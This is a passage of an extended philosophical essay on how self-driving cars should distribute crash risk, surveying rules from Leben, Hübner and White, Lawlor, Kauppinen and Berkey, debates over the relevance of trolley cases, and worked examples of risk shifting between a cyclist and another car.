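Continuity implies that a gamble between death and no injury is better than a certain bruise if the chance of death is small enough. Someone who always chooses by maximin would refuse the gamble however small that chance, because death is its worst outcome. Hardly anyone lives that way, since we accept a small risk of death whenever we cross a road to buy a newspaper. A Rawlsian can reject continuity, but must then explain why people behind the veil of ignorance should be so much more cautious than they are in ordinary life.

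Keeling also doubts that Rawls's theory applies to chances of survival. Rawls was concerned with "primary goods", the things people want whatever else they want. Survival may be one of these, but a probability of survival is only a chance of getting one. Leben's rule also treats probability oddly, because the car compares one person's 0.05 chance of survival with another's 0.04 but ignores how likely anybody is to be either person.

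Protecting whoever is most likely to die also creates a perverse incentive, since a motorcyclist could gain protection by leaving his helmet at home. Leben replies that such dilemmas are rare and that protective gear would help the motorcyclist in every other crash. His reply seems right about how people would behave, but it doesn't address the unfairness to the motorcyclist who wore a helmet.

Leben allows that his rule could distinguish between people by replacing survival probabilities with quality-adjusted life years, which health services use to compare treatments by how much healthy life they bring. The car would then need to know about the health of everybody nearby. Philosophical Disquisitions suggests that people could carry devices that broadcast this information, but says the social drawbacks would be significant.

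### People who were out of the way

Hübner and White would have a car minimise harm among the people already involved in a crash, but forbid it to involve anyone else. They offer two accounts of who is uninvolved, one of which uses Foot's distinction between the duty not to injure people and the duty to help them. On this account, anyone who would be unaffected if the car took no action is uninvolved, and the car may not injure them to rescue someone else.

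The other account comes from an example in Thomson's early work. Five railway workmen have been warned about the danger on their track and receive extra pay for it. A picnicker is on another track because the mayor invited him and promised that it was safe. Thomson thought the mayor should not turn a trolley towards the picnicker, even to save the five workmen. The picnicker has a stronger claim to safety because of what people have told him and what he has agreed to. Hübner and White suggest that someone in a roadside café likewise has a stronger claim than people who have entered traffic knowing its risks.

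Both accounts protect the bystander, but they seem to differ on the passenger. On the claims account, he is involved because he chose to travel by car, so the car should hit the wall. On the rights account, taken literally, the car should brake and hit the four pedestrians, because the passenger would have been safe if it had stayed in its lane. Hübner and White deliberately don't choose between the accounts. They also concede that Foot might not have applied her distinction here, because the driver of her tram would injure someone on either track.

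The claims account avoids that problem, but it depends on people in traffic having accepted its dangers. That is more plausible for someone driving for pleasure than for someone who has to cross a main road to reach a bus stop.

Lawlor (2021), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, defends a simpler rule, that a self-driving car should brake but not swerve unless it can swerve without putting anyone else at risk. Like Keeling, he finds trolley cases useful for thinking about cars, and he argues for his rule by comparing such cases. In one, a woman judges correctly that she has time to run across a car's lane. Five friends run after her without looking properly, and a seventh person stays on the pavement. The car can hit the five, swerve right into the woman or swerve left into the person on the pavement.

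Nearly everybody rules out swerving onto the pavement, although this would be no worse than hitting the woman if only numbers mattered. Lawlor explains this by calling the pavement a safe space, which a car may not enter to reduce casualties elsewhere. He extends the idea to anybody who is "not somewhere they should not be", including the woman, who is out of the car's lane by the time it arrives. If the car were allowed to swerve into her, she would be killed because her friends were careless.

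The passenger's seat is a safe space too, so in our example the car would brake. A safe space only limits what the car may do to the people in it, so the rule does not always protect the passenger. Lawlor applies the limit even when the passengers are in great danger. In one case, a truck appears in front of a car carrying five people. If the car stays in its lane, there is a 90% chance of a collision, which would give each passenger a 40% chance of dying. If it swerves, it has a 10% chance of hitting a pedestrian on the pavement, who would then have a 10% chance of dying. Staying in the lane therefore leads to 1.8 expected deaths among the passengers, compared with 0.01 for the pedestrian if the car swerves, but Lawlor says it should not swerve.

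Lawlor argues that a surgeon may not perform a procedure on an unwilling patient that carries a 1% risk of death, even to save five others. He thinks anyone who would allow the car to swerve has to explain why the two cases differ. One possible explanation is that people who walk beside roads already live with small risks from traffic and benefit from rules that sometimes increase them, whereas patients don't expect a check-up to lead to surgery for a stranger's benefit. Lawlor would allow a negligible risk, but he says only that the limit is well below 1%. That limit matters as much as the rule itself for a car that constantly makes small adjustments near people.

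Lawlor also replies to the charge that it is irrational to prefer a rule under which more people die. A careful pedestrian might be safer if cars never swerved into people, because her safety would depend less on how recklessly others behaved. People would also have more reason to be careful, which might make the roads safer overall. His argument doesn't depend on these predictions, and he points out that even someone who needed a kidney could rationally vote against a survival lottery.

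### The people who caused the danger

Many readers will think that the five friends should bear the risk because they ran into the road. Kauppinen bases his view on this idea. In his main case, three students race each other over a wall and land in front of a truck. The driver can hit them or steer into Sven, who is walking on the footpath. Kauppinen thinks it would be wrong to hit Sven, even though steering into him would put one life at risk instead of three.

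Kauppinen says that the students are liable, meaning that they have lost the right not to bear this particular risk through their actions. This doesn't mean that they deserve to die. He considers people liable if they could have known that they might create a dangerous situation, could have avoided it without an unreasonable burden, and acted voluntarily. He supports this by distinguishing the bad luck of losing one's own gamble, as the students did, from the bad luck of suffering from other people's gamble, as Sven would.

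In a companion case, the three people in the road are marathon runners who went the wrong way because of misleading signs. They reasonably believe the road is closed to traffic, so they are not liable, and the driver should steer towards the one pedestrian to save the three. Lawlor would protect the pedestrian in both cases, as would Hübner and White.

Kauppinen's view implies that a self-driving car should sometimes endanger its own passenger, even one who has done nothing blameworthy. Kauppinen imagines Jerry, who keeps his car in good order, being carried by a freak malfunction towards Janey, who is sunbathing in a park. The car can hit her or plunge into a ravine with Jerry inside. Jerry is slightly liable because, unlike Janey, he chose to travel in a heavy machine that he knew could endanger people. A human driver might be excused for refusing to sacrifice herself, but a programmer's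 own life isn't at stake, so she should direct the risk towards Jerry. Since his liability is slight, Kauppinen suggests that the car could choose at random, perhaps with a 4/5 chance of endangering him and a 1/5 chance of endangering Janey.

Other philosophers, including Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, deny that Jerry is responsible, because he has done nothing that other users of such cars don't do. Kauppinen replies that this clears him of blame, but that liability concerns which of two people should bear a harm that one of them helped to cause.

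Kauppinen himself raises a more serious, practical objection, which is that the car would have to know why somebody was in the road. In one of Lawlor's examples, high winds blow two pedestrians off the pavement, which would be hard for a car to detect. In another, a motorcyclist jumps a red light with a passenger on the back, and only the motorcyclist is at fault. When Kauppinen wrote, self-driving cars still sometimes misread traffic lights. Their vision has improved since, but even perfect cameras can't show that somebody out of view pushed a man into the road. He concludes that we might need human drivers where cars mix with many pedestrians, although this would probably mean more crashes. It isn't clear that humans would be much better at judging fault. The truck driver in his example works out from the students' appearance that they have been to a party, and few drivers could do that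 in the second before a collision.

### Where the rules diverge

Applied to the original example, the rules give the following results.

| Rule | What the car does | What it needs to know about each person |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise total harm | Mounts the pavement | Chance of survival |
| Protect the passenger | Brakes | Chance of survival, for the passenger only |
| Maximin (Leben) | Brakes | Chance of survival |
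| Limit by claims (Hübner and White) | Hits the wall | Chance of survival, and whether the person accepted the risks of traffic |
| Limit by rights (Hübner and White) | Brakes, on a literal reading | Chance of survival, and whether the car would hit the person if it took no action |
| Don't swerve into others (Lawlor) | Brakes | Whether the person is in a safe space |
| Liability (Kauppinen) | Brakes if the pedestrians were reckless, hits the wall if they were blameless | Chance of survival, and responsibility for the danger |

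Harm minimisation and the basic form of maximin treat people as interchangeable. If the bystander and a pedestrian swapped places and chances of survival, the car should still take the same path under either rule. The other rules depend on where people are or what they have done. None of these rules uses age, sex or social status directly, but older people are usually less likely to survive an impact, so a car that calculates survival chances may still treat them differently.

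Several rules require the car to brake, but for largely unrelated reasons. If the passenger were more likely to survive hitting the wall than the pedestrians were to survive being hit, the car would swerve under Leben's rule but still brake under Lawlor's. If the wall were a thick hedge that only bruised the passenger, Kauppinen would presumably want the car to hit it even if the pedestrians had been careless, since liability comes in degrees and death is a severe penalty for carelessness. A car that put its passenger's safety above everything else would still run over all four pedestrians.

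### What a company may offer its customers

A company might still want to sell that car, since Bonnefon's participants preferred to buy one that put their safety first. Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, argues that no company should be the first to sell one. He is mainly concerned with the years when self-driving and human-driven cars share the roads.

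Berkey gives the example of a bus that swerves around an animal on a cliffside road and into the path of a self-driving car. If the car stays in its lane, the bus driver will almost certainly swerve back, with a 90% chance of taking himself and 30 passengers over the edge. If the car drives into the cliff wall instead, its only occupant has a 10% chance of dying. So protecting one customer from a 10% risk leads to about 28 expected deaths on the bus.

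In another of his cases, a self-driving SUV can avoid a stopped car by cutting across the path of an oncoming truck. The SUV will probably escape untouched, but the truck has a 63% chance of hitting the stopped car and killing both people in it. A car programmed to put its occupants first can therefore cause a fatal crash between other vehicles.

Berkey expects self-driving cars to be expensive at first. If they prioritize their occupants, wealthier people will shift danger onto people who can't afford one. He proposes that companies program their cars to spread the risks of the road as equally as possible unless there is a compelling moral reason not to, such as reducing total harm. He also thinks pedestrians and cyclists may be entitled to more protection than people in vehicles, because they impose little or no risk on others.

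The best argument for putting occupants first is that people who switch to a safer car reduce the danger to everyone, and so deserve a larger share of the benefit. Berkey would accept this argument if everyone could afford to switch, but not if safety depends on income. His objection would weaken if cheap driverless taxis replaced private cars, but he expects such rides to cost more than running an ordinary car for some time.

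Critics might also point out that manufacturers already sell large SUVs, which protect the people inside but endanger those in smaller cars. Berkey replies that this is troubling too, and that we overlook it because most safety features don't endanger anyone else. A harder objection is that even selfish self-driving cars might make everybody safer than they are now, and that buyers might refuse any other kind. If the only choice were between selfish self-driving cars and none, Berkey would choose the selfish ones. He doubts that it is, because companies could explain to buyers that riding in a car that minimises harm is still much safer than driving themselves.

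Berkey admits that the restriction is fragile. Once one company sells cars that put their occupants first, customers will buy them, and a rival that refuses to sell such cars will lose sales without making the roads any fairer. He thinks it is then permissible for the rival to sell them too. He would prefer a law requiring every company to minimise harm, at least roughly, which is close to Gogoll and Müller's solution.

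Berkey thinks such a law would also spread risk fairly evenly, because people usually can't predict which position they will occupy in a crash. He allows for exceptions, such as somebody who always drives the same road in the same direction, on the side that the cars sacrifice, but he considers them unusual. They may be more common than he supposes, because a person who can't afford a car walks or cycles every day and never has an equal chance of being the passenger.

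## Do trolley cases tell us anything about real driving?

Philosophers tested these rules mainly on imaginary crashes in which every option puts somebody in danger. Critics say that these crashes are nearly impossible, that trolley cases leave out risk and responsibility, that modern driving software doesn't reason from principles, and that the question is political. Keeling defends trolley cases against each objection. He concedes more than his paper's title suggests, and one of his main replies fails if it matters how a car spreads risk as well as whom it hurts.

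### Would a car ever have the choice?

People in the car industry tend to dismiss the trolley problem. In August 2026 David Twohig, who had worked for the driverless taxi company Waymo, called it a myth, arguing that a self-driving car could, in theory, always prevent an accident. The French motoring site Caradisiac reported his argument in *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* and ended its summary with a sceptical "Vraiment ?" ("Really?").

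Nyholm recounts that Christoph von Hugo, who represented Mercedes at a Paris motor show in 2016, told an interviewer that the company's self-driving cars would save their occupants first. He argued that theirs might be the only deaths the car could be sure of preventing. After a public outcry, he complained that he had been quoted out of context, and Mercedes said it had not decided the issue.

Twohig's claim is too strong, because Goodall's car, stopped at a red light and hemmed in by traffic, can't avoid being hit by an approaching truck. But a trolley case requires a choice about how to crash as well as an unavoidable crash, and this car has no such choice.

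The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2018 that these two conditions may not hold at the same time. Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of a car that could swerve into a wall. At low speed the car has time to choose, but hitting the wall will probably only injure its passenger, while hitting the pedestrian might kill them. The harms are then too unequal for a standard trolley case. If the car is going fast enough for the wall to kill its passenger, it probably won't have time to act deliberately. Adding a brake failure to the example doesn't help much, because the same fault may disable other systems too. Himmelreich presented this as a worry rather than a proof, since it depends on engineering facts.

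In *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory*, Davnall (2019) argues that a working car should always make its best emergency stop when someone is inside its braking distance, so it never faces the trolley dilemma. Tyres share limited grip between braking and turning, so a car that swerves brakes less effectively and may skid. A car that brakes in a straight line loses energy quickly, and halving its speed removes three quarters of the energy it would carry into a collision.

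Both arguments work best when the danger comes from the car's own speed. In *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, Nyholm and Smids (2016) describe a case where it comes from another vehicle. A heavy truck leaves its lane and heads for a self-driving car with five passengers. The car can save them only by swerving onto the pavement, where it will probably kill an elderly pedestrian. The car's brakes, steering and computer all work, and it may even be moving slowly. But braking won't save the passengers if the truck keeps coming, because the truck supplies most of the speed and weight. Such crashes must be rare, but neither argument rules them out.

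The low-speed crash Himmelreich describes also involves a moral choice. Choosing between a pedestrian's life and a passenger's broken leg is easier than choosing between two lives, but a car that always put its passenger first would still make the wrong choice.

### Gases and motorcyclists

Keeling is willing to grant, for the sake of argument, that no car will ever meet a trolley case. He denies that this would make such cases irrelevant, and compares them with the ideal gas law in physics:

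$$PV=nRT$$

Keeling thinks trolley cases work in a similar way to the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure to its volume, temperature and amount. The law describes a gas whose particles take up no space and lose no energy when they collide. No such gas exists, but the law still predicts quite well how the pressure in a sealed tank of air rises when the tank gets hotter. Trolley cases likewise leave out most of a situation so that we can see which features make an act right or wrong, and some of those features also occur in real traffic.

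In a 2019 paper, Julian De Freitas, Sam Anthony and George Alvarez wrote that the main safety goal for any driver is to avoid harm, and that better self-driving cars are "utterly unlikely to come from considering trolley dilemmas". Keeling agrees about the engineering, but says that faulting trolley cases for this is like criticising a hammer for being a bad screwdriver. In his view, trolley cases are for testing moral claims, and they refute the claim that only harm matters. If only harm mattered, a surgeon would be required to kill one patient whose organs could save five.

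Keeling has another example for readers who think surgeons are too different from cars. A motorcyclist is skidding across the road towards a crowd on the pavement. If a self-driving car brakes, he will slide into the pedestrians and kill them. If it accelerates into him, it will kill him but deflect the skid, and the crowd will be unharmed. Accelerating leads to fewer deaths, but Keeling thinks the car is allowed to brake, because it matters whether a car does harm or merely allows it.

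His verdict on the motorcyclist is plausible, but it doesn't refute De Freitas and colleagues. They called avoiding harm the main safety goal, but they didn't claim that nothing else can make an act wrong. A car that brakes has arguably avoided doing harm, too. The example is more useful to an engineer who has been told to minimise harm and must decide whether to count deaths the car could prevent only by killing someone.

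The comparison with gases also has a weakness. Physicists can measure where the ideal gas law fails, for instance at very high pressure, but nobody can test a moral principle that way. Keeling says we should expect the difference between doing and allowing harm to matter in real crashes unless we have good reason to think otherwise. But the philosopher Shelly Kagan argued in 1988 that a feature can matter in one situation and make no difference in another, because moral features interact. He called the opposite assumption the additive fallacy. If Kagan is right, a trolley case can suggest what to look for on the road, but we still have to judge whether it matters there.

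### Does risk need a different kind of reasoning?

Nyholm and Smids think trolley cases leave out uncertainty, which is essential to real driving. They show this by adding detail to their truck story. The car can recognise the type of truck but not the weight of its load. The truck driver may steer back, or brake half a second before the impact and make it much less severe. The car can only estimate how slippery the road is, and the pedestrian may jump out of the way.

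Nyholm and Smids conclude that reasoning about risk, which trolley cases never require, is "categorically different" from reasoning about known facts. Many people would object to swerving if it were certain to kill the pedestrian. But if he had only a 1% chance of dying, Nyholm and Smids suggest, many would think it right to swerve and save the five passengers.

Keeling replies with the standard model of decisions under risk. The car doesn't know which of several possible worlds, $\omega_1$ to $\omega_n$, is the real one. In one of them the pedestrian jumps clear, and in another he doesn't. An action has an outcome $x_i$ in each world. The car's credence, *cr*, is how strongly it believes that a given world is the real one, from 0 to 1. Its utility function, *u*, measures how good or bad each outcome is morally. The best-known rule tells the car to choose the action with the highest total:

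$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} cr(\omega_i)\,u(x_i)$$

This is much like Goodall's formula for scoring paths, except that Keeling's outcomes include how a harm came about, so the car killing someone can have lower utility than the car letting someone die. Keeling uses trolley cases only to work out the utility function. The credences supply the probabilities separately. He thinks it is pointless to discuss expected utility until we have settled what utility is.

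We can test this reply with invented numbers. Suppose the truck is certain to kill all five passengers if the car stays in its lane. Letting one person die has a utility of −1, and killing the pedestrian has a utility of −*k*. If swerving has a probability *p* of killing him, it has an expected utility of −*pk*, while staying has an expected utility of −5. The car should therefore swerve if *pk* is less than 5.

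Let *k* be 10. If the pedestrian is certain to die, swerving scores −10 and the car should stay in its lane. If his risk of death is 1%, swerving scores −0.1 and the car should swerve. The same values produce both judgments that Nyholm and Smids describe, so the change in people's answers doesn't show that risk requires a different kind of moral reasoning.

However, a trolley case doesn't narrow down *k* nearly enough to guide a car's decisions. If someone objects to certainly killing the pedestrian, we learn only that *k* is more than 5. If it is 600, even a 1% risk scores −6, and the car should stay in its lane. And if killing a bystander were infinitely bad, the car could never do anything that might kill one, so it could not drive at all. Surveys can narrow the range by varying the number of people saved, as the Swedish one did. But Lawlor had to consider risky cases directly to set his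 limit on the risk to a pedestrian, and even then he gave no exact figure.

### Can a car give people a fair chance?

Keeling's separation between utility and probability has a more serious problem with fairness. Suppose a car can't avoid injuring one of two cyclists, Amir and Bea, who are alike in every way that matters. One driving policy always injures Amir, while another gives each cyclist an equal chance of being injured.

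| Policy | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always Amir | Amir injured | Amir injured |
| Toss a coin | Amir injured | Bea injured |

If we describe every outcome as "one cyclist injured", the two policies have the same outcome in every world, and Keeling's model treats such actions as equivalent. Even if we specify which cyclist is injured, the expected utilities are still equal if the injuries are equally bad. But the coin toss seems fairer, since it gives Amir a chance of escaping injury. The economist Peter Diamond made much the same objection to Harsanyi's theory in 1967.

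Keeling could answer that his outcomes are broad enough to include how an injury came about. An injury to Amir after a fair draw would then be a less bad outcome than the same injury under a policy that always picks him. The formula would still work, but the utility of an injury would depend on the probabilities that led to it, so we could no longer settle the utilities first and add the probabilities afterwards.

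Trolley cases can't tell us what an even chance is worth, because everyone in them knows who will be harmed. For that, we need thought experiments that specify the chances, such as Kauppinen's weighted random choice between Jerry and Janey. These aren't trolley cases by Keeling's definition.

The gap matters more in ordinary driving, where nobody gets hurt on most trips. Two policies might have identical safety records for months, even though one put nearly all the danger on Amir.

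### Who is to blame, and for what?

Nyholm says that when teachers present the footbridge case, a student often asks whether someone who pushed the man would go to prison, and the teacher usually tells the student to set the law aside. Nyholm and Smids think this may be fine in a philosophy class, but that people who program cars can't do the same and have to consider who is responsible for making cars safe and who should answer for a crash.

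Real crashes raise moral questions about how self-driving cars are designed and tested. In 2016 a Google test car hit a bus, and the company accepted part of the responsibility and promised to make its software better at predicting what buses would do. Two years later an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (LaCroix, 2022) reports that the software kept changing how it classified her and made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. That crash involved no choice between victims, and the moral questions were why the software had such a gap and why Uber was testing it on a public road.

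The philosopher Allen Wood makes a similar complaint about the original trolley stories. On a real railway, he says, the law keeps passers-by away from the switches, and somebody has a duty to stop trams running away. He approves of the novelist Dorothy Allison's response to a story about a lifeboat that can reach either five people or one. She refused to choose and said the only proper question was why there weren't more lifeboats.

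Keeling accepts that responsibility matters and that trolley cases can't provide a complete answer. But if these cases show that the difference between killing and letting die matters, that difference still matters when other factors do too. Kauppinen goes further, using students and marathon runners to show that a thought experiment can include blame.

This answers the objection about the people in the road, but not Wood's. A story that starts with failed brakes can't show who should have maintained them or whether the speed limit was too high.

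### Software that learns

Himmelreich also worried that trolley cases encourage us to imagine a car that looks up a principle and applies it, whereas engineers increasingly train neural networks whose behaviour comes from examples. The political scientist Heather Roff (2018) made a related objection in *The folly of trolleys*, written for the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation. Roff argues that anyone interested in the ethics of these cars should start with the mathematics of how they plan.

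She expected many of them to use a partially observed Markov decision process, a model for making a series of decisions without full information. The car is always in some state, which includes its own speed and the positions of everything around it. Its sensors reveal only part of this, since a parked van may hide a child, so it keeps a set of probabilities for the states it might be in. It takes an action, receives new readings, updates the probabilities and acts again. Each action also earns a reward or incurs a cost. In the usual notation, the car looks for the policy π that maximises

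$$E_\pi\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here *r* is the reward for taking action *a* in state *s* at time *t*, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. *E* is the expected value, used because outcomes are uncertain. In 2015 a team of engineers used this approach to decide when a car should overtake a slower vehicle and how to merge into traffic, taking into account passengers' comfort and wish to arrive quickly.

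The model has no single moment of decision like the one at Thomson's switch. A car trained this way would also have to go through a trolley case hundreds or thousands of times to learn a response. Roff mentions a drone that crashed 11,500 times while learning to navigate. The engineers would have to decide beforehand which response to reward, so they couldn't use the training to find the right answer to the dilemma.

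Keeling concedes that the objection is decisive against philosophers, including Leben, who offer trolley-based rules as software for cars. Apart from the problem with learned software, these rules also assume that a car has information about how many people are involved and how likely each is to survive.

He thinks philosophers should do something else, which he explains by distinguishing a decision procedure, a method for deciding what to do, from a criterion of rightness, an account of what makes an act right. A utilitarian may believe that an act is right if it produces the most happiness, but also that people produce more happiness when they act out of gratitude or kindness than when they try to calculate it. Similarly, a theory of crashes could help engineers and others discuss a design without being programmed into the car.

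Keeling's example is the Principle of Permissible Harm, which the philosopher Frances Kamm developed from trolley cases. Roughly, it permits an event that saves the greater number even if that event also kills someone, but it forbids killing someone merely as a means of bringing about such an event. Turning the trolley itself saves the five people and also kills the one. Pushing the man off the footbridge does not itself save the five, but kills him as a means of stopping the trolley, which does save them.

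Keeling doesn't defend the principle or explain how an engineer should use it. A car that brakes late or passes too close to a cyclist isn't using anyone as a means, so Kamm's distinction would rarely affect what the car does. Distinguishing between causing a danger and failing to prevent one would probably be more useful, as would judging how much risk one person may impose on another.

Hübner and White point out in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* that learned software doesn't avoid the moral question, because a car's general controls can determine how it crashes even without an explicit rule. Roff doesn't deny this. She wants engineers to be open about what they reward, and the reward *r* in her model plays much the same role as *u* in Keeling's. Neither Roff nor Keeling thinks we can learn what to value from training, but they disagree about whether we can learn it from trolley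 cases.

### Is it a political question?

People have argued about trolley cases for decades without agreeing, and Himmelreich doubted that any solution would win broad acceptance. He thought self-driving cars raise the political problem of how people who disagree about morality can settle on shared rules. Nyholm and Smids also stressed that citizens, lawyers, engineers and manufacturers can negotiate how cars should behave, rather than leaving the decision to one person, and can consider anything they think relevant.

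Keeling agrees that the public has to accept the rules, but he doesn't think acceptance is enough to make them good. If a society chose an immoral rule, the rule's immorality would be a reason to reject it. He also doubts that moral arguments make people less willing to accept rules. The best arguments for laws against theft and murder are partly moral, and nearly everyone accepts those laws.

Part of this reply doesn't address what Himmelreich meant. Keeling takes "social choice" in the economist's sense of a formula that turns everybody's preferences into a collective ranking. Nyholm points out that Himmelreich used the phrase more loosely, for a compromise reached by democratic deliberation. Moral arguments could play a large part in such deliberation.

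In *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?*, Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez make a more radical version of the objection. They criticise Himmelreich and Roff for calling the problem political while still describing their own work as ethics. They argue that "What shall I do?" is a moral question when other people's interests are at stake, while "What shall we do?" is a political question about a community's aims and how to achieve them. Suppose someone who is late for a meeting could pay to override some of a car's safety features. Whether that person should pay is a moral question, but whether the law should allow it is a political one.

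They think the rules for self-driving cars are of the second kind. A car has no interests to weigh and doesn't wonder about anything. It is part of a transport system that a society sets up to move people and goods. Lawmakers should therefore ask which rules best serve the society's aims, and take its moral beliefs into account as facts without treating them as authoritative.

This view is right about who has to decide, and it explains why a verdict about one driver doesn't automatically become a law. But it also implies that a political decision is good or bad according to the community's own aims. If a community ranked its aims so that homeless pedestrians counted for little, a rule that endangered them might count as good politics. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues could still condemn the rule on moral grounds, since they allow that any political decision can also be judged morally. That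 brings back the moral question, which trolley cases may help answer.

### Are our intuitions any good?

Many of these arguments rely on people's reactions to imaginary cases. Himmelreich's last worry was that these reactions are poor evidence, because we learn to judge familiar situations and the imaginary cases are nothing like them.

Some experiments suggest that our intuitions about trolley cases are unreliable. The psychologist Joshua Greene found that most people object to pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, but a majority accept dropping him through a trapdoor with a switch. He dies either way, and in both versions his body stops the trolley. It's hard to think of a moral principle that would justify the difference. Roff adds that people are inconsistent even about simple gambles, as the economists Maurice Allais and Daniel Ellsberg showed, so their intuitions about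 risk may be no more reliable.

LaCroix objects to using these reactions as a benchmark. Computer scientists measure progress with benchmarks, which combine a set of data with a way of scoring a system's answers. In image recognition, the score shows how often a system labels a picture correctly. Some researchers have proposed using moral dilemmas in the same way, treating the Moral Machine responses as the correct answers. LaCroix calls this a category mistake because the score measures how closely a system matches the average respondent, which is a fact about people rather than about ethics. He worries that a company could then advertise a car as ethical because it scored well.

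He considers the reply that there are no moral facts and that public opinion is therefore the best standard available. He accepts that the survey data would then be the right tool, but says researchers should admit they are measuring social acceptability, which he thinks many fail to do.

LaCroix also claims more broadly that moral dilemmas are designed to have no right answers. He thinks a dilemma only draws out our intuitions, and any conclusion takes the form "if you have these intuitions, then this explains them". That would undermine Keeling's argument as well as the benchmarks, because a trolley case can't refute a moral theory unless our verdict on the case is correct.

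LaCroix's claim goes too far, because not every trolley case is an open dilemma. Nearly everyone agrees about the surgeon case, and Keeling needs only a few judgments that firm to show that the number of deaths isn't all that matters. The trapdoor result is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to build a detailed theory from dozens of variations, as Kamm does, or derive exact weights from a survey than it is for Keeling.

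### What each side can keep

Nyholm has become less critical of trolley comparisons since his paper with Smids. In 2023 he recommended using trolley cases alongside legal reasoning and other kinds of ethics. He argues that the comparison is bound to be useful, because even listing the differences between trolleys and cars shows us what matters about cars. But by that standard, almost any poor comparison would be useful too.

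Keeling's more specific claim is easier to defend. Trolley cases can show that a simple principle, such as always minimising deaths, has consequences that hardly anyone would accept. They can also draw attention to distinctions that a programmer might overlook, such as that between causing a death and allowing it. Neither use requires realistic cases or depends on how the software works.

The critics are right that trolley cases can't determine the numbers in a cost function, how much risk a car may impose on someone, or how it should divide risk between people. Roff also quotes the legal scholar Barbara Fried, who points out that trolley cases usually present a single decision, and readers aren't asked what would happen if everyone applied the same principle in many cases. A self-driving car's software does apply the same principle in many cases, mostly in situations that look nothing like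 a dilemma, such as approaching a crosswalk with a poor view or turning across oncoming traffic.

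## How does ordinary driving distribute risk among road users?

A self-driving car distributes risk through routine choices, such as its speed, following distance and position in the lane. Some of these choices benefit everyone nearby. If another driver cuts in and the car brakes in time, nobody faces more danger so that someone else can face less. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, call such situations ethically straightforward. Harder situations arise because roads are often too narrow for a car to keep well away from everyone at once.

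### Between a cyclist and a car

Suppose a self-driving car is passing a cyclist on its right while another car travels beside it on the left. The self-driving car has three metres of free space to divide between the two gaps. The likelihood of a collision on either side doubles each time the gap on that side shrinks by 20 cm. Hitting the cyclist does ten times as much harm as hitting the other car. The table shows what would happen over ten million such passes. All the figures are invented.

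| Gap to cyclist | Gap to other car | Collisions with cyclist | Collisions with other car | All collisions | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 m | 1.7 m | 16 | 4 | 20 | 164 |
| 1.5 m | 1.5 m | 8 | 8 | 16 | 88 |
| 1.7 m | 1.3 m | 4 | 16 | 20 | 56 |
| 1.9 m | 1.1 m | 2 | 32 | 34 | 52 |
| 2.1 m | 0.9 m | 1 | 64 | 65 | 74 |

A car that minimised the number of collisions would drive in the middle. Of these five positions, the one with the least expected harm is 40 cm further from the cyclist, although it leads to more than twice as many collisions. Moving there is an example of risk shifting, in which a manoeuvre lowers one road user's risk by raising another's. The cyclist's risk falls by three quarters, while the risk of a collision with the other car quadruples. The self-driving car's passengers share the risk of that collision, since another car is more likely to hurt them than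 a bicycle is. Software that minimised only their risk would drive closer to the cyclist.

We can also work out the best position exactly. Let *S* be the number of times more harmful it is to hit the cyclist, *h* the distance over which the probability halves, and *d* how far the car moves from the middle, away from the cyclist. The expected harm is proportional to

$$S\cdot 2^{-d/h}+2^{d/h}$$

The two terms always multiply to *S*, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

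$$d=\frac{h}{2}\log_2 S$$

With *S* at 10 and *h* at 20 cm, the car should move about 33 cm. If *S* were 1, both rules would keep it in the middle. Whoever sets *S* therefore also decides where the car drives. Real probabilities would be less regular. Cyclists swerve around potholes, for example, so even the position with the fewest collisions may not be in the middle.

Krügel (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, argues that engineers mostly try to prevent collisions, and that their papers often call other vehicles "obstacles". Philosophers have mostly asked how to distribute the harm once a collision is certain. Path-planning software has to deal with both problems, and IEAI's *Autonomous driving new algorithm distributes risk fairly* points out that in doing so, the software decides, at least implicitly, who bears more risk.

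Slowing down usually makes a collision less likely and less severe. But it makes the trip longer, and braking to keep away from the vehicle in front may increase the risk from the one behind.

In Streetsblog USA's *The False Trolley Problem at the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025), the engineer Christian Gerdes objects to a self-driving car protecting a cyclist by leaving its lane and hitting a car that was obeying the law. He argues that this "harms someone who is not part of the dilemma at hand", much like the swerves that Hübner and White rule out. The objection is persuasive about swerving into another car, but it is harder to apply to a car that stays in its lane, because every position there puts some risk on both neighbours. Even the centre of the lane is not necessarily neutral, since the lines were probably painted without considering how to share risk between a particular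 cyclist and driver.

Streetsblog USA suggests avoiding the trade-off by putting the cyclist in a protected lane that cars can't physically enter. Such a lane works better than any choice of *S*, but the car still needs a driving policy for streets without one.

### Goodall's conditions

Goodall (2016) proposes that self-driving cars handle these choices through risk management, as people already do with hazards such as radiation and flooding. Managers of a nuclear reactor, for instance, can weigh the risk of a meltdown against the cost of making the reactor safer. A car could weigh much smaller events in the same way if someone converts them into a common unit.

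Converting deaths and travel time into dollars can have odd results. Goodall quotes two figures that the US Department of Transportation recommended in 2015, $9.4 million for preventing a death and $13.30 for saving one person an hour of travel. At those values, one death is equivalent to about 707,000 hours, or roughly 80 years, of other people's travel time. The calculation could therefore justify an extra death if a fleet saved its passengers more time than that in total by passing cyclists a little closer.

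The Google patent about changing lanes to see a traffic light similarly assigns a combined penalty of 6.5 to its four crash risks, but a penalty of 50 to interfering with a planned right turn. These figures are only illustrations, but they show how easily an inconvenience that is sure to happen can outweigh a small chance of killing someone.

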